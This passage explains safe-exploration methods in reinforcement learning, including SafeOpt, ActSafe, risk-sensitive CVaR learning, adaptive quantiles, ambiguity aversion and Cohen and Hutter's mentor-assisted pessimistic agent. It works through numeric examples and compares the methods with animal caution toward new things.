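SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a safety limit from the first trial. It starts with settings the programmer knows are safe and adds others only when the evidence shows they are safe too.

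For example, a program might adjust the speed of a large fan that breaks if its vibration exceeds 10 units. The engineers know that a speed of 1 is safe and that vibration changes by at most 2 units for each unit of speed. If the program measures a vibration of 4 at speed 1, the vibration at speed 4 cannot be more than 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The program can therefore safely test any speed up to 4, and it learns most about higher speeds by testing speed 4.

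| Speed tested | Vibration measured | Highest speed now certainly safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 6.6 |

The program is pessimistic about harm, in that it assumes vibration rises as fast as it possibly could, but optimistic about information, in that it picks the speed that could teach it most. If it chose speeds only to save electricity, it might never get this far. Suppose the fan is efficient at speeds 2 and 6 but not at 4. A program that always moved towards lower electricity use would settle at 2 and never find out that 6 was safe.

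The method can also miss safe options. Many machines shake badly at one speed and run smoothly above it. If this fan's vibration peaks at 11 units at speed 7.5 and falls to 4 at speed 12, the program will never reach 12, because it cannot cross the dangerous speeds in between.

Real measurements contain errors, so practical versions use a range of plausible values instead of a single number. SafeOpt and its relatives work well for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, but are hard to use with the large neural networks of modern reinforcement learning. ActSafe extends the idea to whole policies:

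1. The program starts with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or a human demonstration.
2. It learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, and keeps track of how uncertain the model is.
3. For each policy, it calculates the expected cost under the worst model that still fits the data. It rules out every policy for which this cost is above the limit.
4. From the remaining policies, it runs the one that would take it where its model is most uncertain.
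5. It updates the model with the results. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass the test in step 3.
6. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking information for its own sake and pursues the ordinary reward, still within the limit.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the surroundings respond smoothly to the program's actions and that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

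In two simple simulated tasks, one of which was to swing up a pendulum, ActSafe never broke the safety limits during ten episodes of learning. A version without the pessimism did break them, as did another exploration method, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

In harder tasks, where a simulated robot had to navigate by camera, the researchers used several neural networks and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. Untrained networks can't yet predict danger, so the researchers first let the program collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the methods they compared it with, though one of these earned slightly more reward. The warm-up was less than 5% of the training data, but a real robot could do a lot of damage in 200,000 steps, so the researchers suggest collecting this data under supervision.

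### A cautious goal does not make learning cautious

A person who needs a knee replacement will have the operation once or twice, so she may care more about how badly it could go than about the average result. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, designed a program for such cases. It explores optimistically to quickly find the policy with the best CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes.

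The program records the outcomes of each action. Before choosing, it moves a probability of *c*/√*n* from each action's worst outcomes to the best possible outcome, where *n* is the number of times it has tried the action and *c* is a constant. In this invented example, *c* is 0.5, the best possible outcome is 20, and the goal is to maximise the average of the worst quarter of outcomes.

| | Steady treatment | Risky treatment |
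|---|---|---|
| Times tried | 100 | 25 |
| Results so far | always 5 | 0 in 20% of cases, 10 in 80% |
| Probability moved to a result of 20 | 5% | 10% |
| Average of worst quarter, from the data | 5 | 2 |
| Average of worst quarter, after the move | 5 | 6 |

The program chooses the risky treatment, although its worst results so far are clearly worse than the steady treatment's. If the results continue in the same proportions, the program will use the risky treatment 20 more times before going back to the steady one, and about four of those results will be 0. Earlier patients bear the risk of finding the cautious policy that later patients get.

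Keramati and colleagues tested the program only on simulated problems, including diabetes and HIV treatment, where it found good policies faster than simpler exploration methods. They recommend it for problems where bad outcomes would not be catastrophic, and treat safe exploration as a different problem.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, describe a program called CVaR-UCBVI that subtracts its exploration bonus. This looks like pessimism, but CVaR-UCBVI subtracts the bonus from the expected shortfall, which is the average amount by which results fall below some level *b*. CVaR is the highest value, over all choices of *b*, of

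*b* − (expected shortfall below *b*) / τ,

where τ is the fraction of worst outcomes that matters. For the risky treatment, the best *b* is 10. The expected shortfall is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the CVaR is 10 − 2/0.25 = 2, as in the table. Subtracting a bonus of 1 from the shortfall raises the CVaR to 10 − 1/0.25 = 6. The program makes the possible harm look smaller, so it is still optimistic.

Wang and colleagues call this safe exploration because they can limit the program's total regret, which is the shortfall between its policies' CVaR and the best possible CVaR, summed over all episodes. However, a low total does not rule out a disaster in any one episode. Greater risk aversion also makes learning harder, because the program has to learn about events it rarely sees. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a program choosing among slot machines, the smallest regret any method can guarantee is proportional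 to 1/√τ, where τ is the fraction of worst outcomes that matter. It is therefore five times as large when τ is 1% as when τ is 25%.

Recent work still combines cautious goals with optimistic learning. The program in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) plans with whichever model gives the best result among those that fit the data.

### Pessimism first, optimism later

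Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, make a program pessimistic at first and optimistic later. For each action, the program has a range of plausible values for what will follow, and it plans with one point in that range. At a quantile of 0.2, it uses a low value that the true one has an estimated 80% chance of exceeding. Raising the quantile from below 0.5 to above it switches the program from penalising uncertain options to favouring them.

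The quantile for each option is

1 − δ × *r* × ln(2*k*) / √*k*,

but never less than a minimum that the programmer sets. Here *k* is the number of the current learning period, *r* is how often the program has tried the option compared with the average, and a larger δ makes the caution last longer. If δ is 2 and the minimum is 0.2, every option starts at 0.20 and then changes as follows.

| Learning period | Option tried an average amount | Option tried a quarter as often |
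|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A timid mouse can lose interest in a toy before it learns that the toy is safe. This program avoids that problem because neglected options become more attractive with time. But it also gives the more favourable quantile to the option it has less data on, which is roughly the reverse of neophobia.

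Song and colleagues tested the program in a simulated river with a tiny reward at the start and a larger one at the far end. In the longer version, programs with quantiles fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 stayed near the start, while the adaptive program explored much further. In another test, a shortcut led to a hole 70% or 90% of the time. The adaptive program lost less reward than one that planned with a randomly chosen plausible model. Extreme caution did not always help, since a fixed quantile of 0.1 could do worse than one of 0.3.

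The program had a 20% chance of getting out of the hole on each attempt, so no mistake was fatal. Song and colleagues also distinguish their method from safe exploration. Their method protects the program from acting on poor estimates, and this protection fades as the program gathers data, whether or not the surroundings are dangerous.

### Unknown odds

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes risk from ambiguity. Under risk, an agent knows the odds but not the result, like a gambler at a roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, it doesn't know the odds either, as may be the case for someone offered an unfamiliar mushroom. An agent can dislike one without disliking the other.

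For example, an agent has to draw a marble from one of two boxes. In one, every marble is worth 0. In the other, every marble is blue, and the agent does not know whether blue marbles are worth −1, 0 or +1. An agent that thinks these values equally likely expects 0 from either box and has no preference. An ambiguity-averse agent values each box by its worst expected reward under any of the three beliefs, so it values the blue box at −1 and chooses the other. If it later learns that blue marbles are worth +1, its beliefs all agree on that value and it switches to the blue box. A risk-averse agent would also avoid a box in which half the marbles were worth −1 and half +1, even if it knew the odds exactly.

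Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to respond to ambiguity instead of programming the response in. They trained several programs separately on white, green and red marbles. The programs learned to give similar estimates for these colours, but their estimates tended to differ for colours they had not been trained on. The researchers then trained another program, which received the average and spread of these estimates but not the marbles themselves. Its training included blue marbles, which were new to the first programs. They tested the whole system on yellow marbles, which had not been used to train any part of it.

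If the blue marbles had given low rewards, the system learned to avoid options on which its members disagreed, and if the rewards had been high, it learned to seek them out. The system therefore needs some bad experiences with other new things to become cautious. Its caution also depends on disagreement, so if all the members make the same confident mistake about a yellow marble, the program on top receives no warning.

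### Asking a mentor

A program could stay fairly safe by doing only what an expert has done in exactly the same situation, but in a complicated world the same situation rarely occurs twice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can act in new situations but sometimes lets a mentor choose for it.

The agent considers many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β, such as 0.95, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models.

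| Model of the world | Probability | Value of old route | Value of new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Models A and B cover only 90%, so the agent also includes C. The worst case is then 0.4 for the old route and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent takes the old route, although the new one is better on average. With a β of 0.5, it would include only model A and take the new route.

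To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one of its models of the world at random, favoring the more probable ones, and draws a model of the mentor in the same way. If it draws A and expects the mentor to take the new route, it values the mentor's choice at 0.9, which is 0.5 better than its own worst case. It asks for help if this advantage is greater than another random number. If that number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks 25% of the time. Each time the mentor takes the new route safely, model C becomes less probable. Once the combined probability of A and B exceeds 95%, the agent takes the new route without help.

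Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The programmer does not have to foresee or describe the event, which is useful if she cannot list every possible disaster. The theorem covers a broad class of events chosen in advance, and assumes that one of the agent's models is true.

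However, the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same pessimism may prevent discoveries. The mentor also does the most dangerous exploring, and the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing a disaster. The agent's calculations are not feasible in general, so a working version would have to approximate them, and the guarantees might no longer hold.

### Guarantees, costs and animal counterparts

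| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee | Main cost | Closest animal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | a measure of harm | no firm limit on harm during learning | harm during training | learning from injuries |
| ActSafe | a safe policy and smooth surroundings | expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | lower reward | exploring from a home base |
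| Optimistic CVaR learning | the range of possible results | low total regret, for CVaR-UCBVI | bad results during learning | curiosity about new things |
| Adaptive quantiles | the possible states and rewards | total regret that grows more slowly than time, on average | slower exploration at first | caution that wears off |
| Ambiguity aversion from training | bad experiences with new things | none | missed opportunities | wariness after a bad experience |
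| Pessimism with a mentor | a mentor and a true model among many | probably no unprecedented events caused by the agent | calculations too large to perform | eating what companions eat |

ActSafe and SafeOpt also resemble a rat that samples a new food. The fan program relies on vibration rising gradually with speed, so it would not protect a machine that fails without warning, just as sampling does not protect a rat from a very concentrated poison. ActSafe measures the harm from each episode when the episode ends, so it would miss harm that appeared a week later, as a rat does when it eats warfarin.

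Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor take the first risk, much as a rat lets its companions do. But the agent defers to the mentor when the mentor's choice seems better than the worst case for its own, whereas the rat learns from whichever companion it meets.

None of the six methods closely matches the way mice may treat large or loud new objects as threats by default. A programmer could do something similar by giving a program different starting beliefs about different kinds of object, but she would have to know which features are associated with danger. Animals can inherit such knowledge from ancestors that survived.
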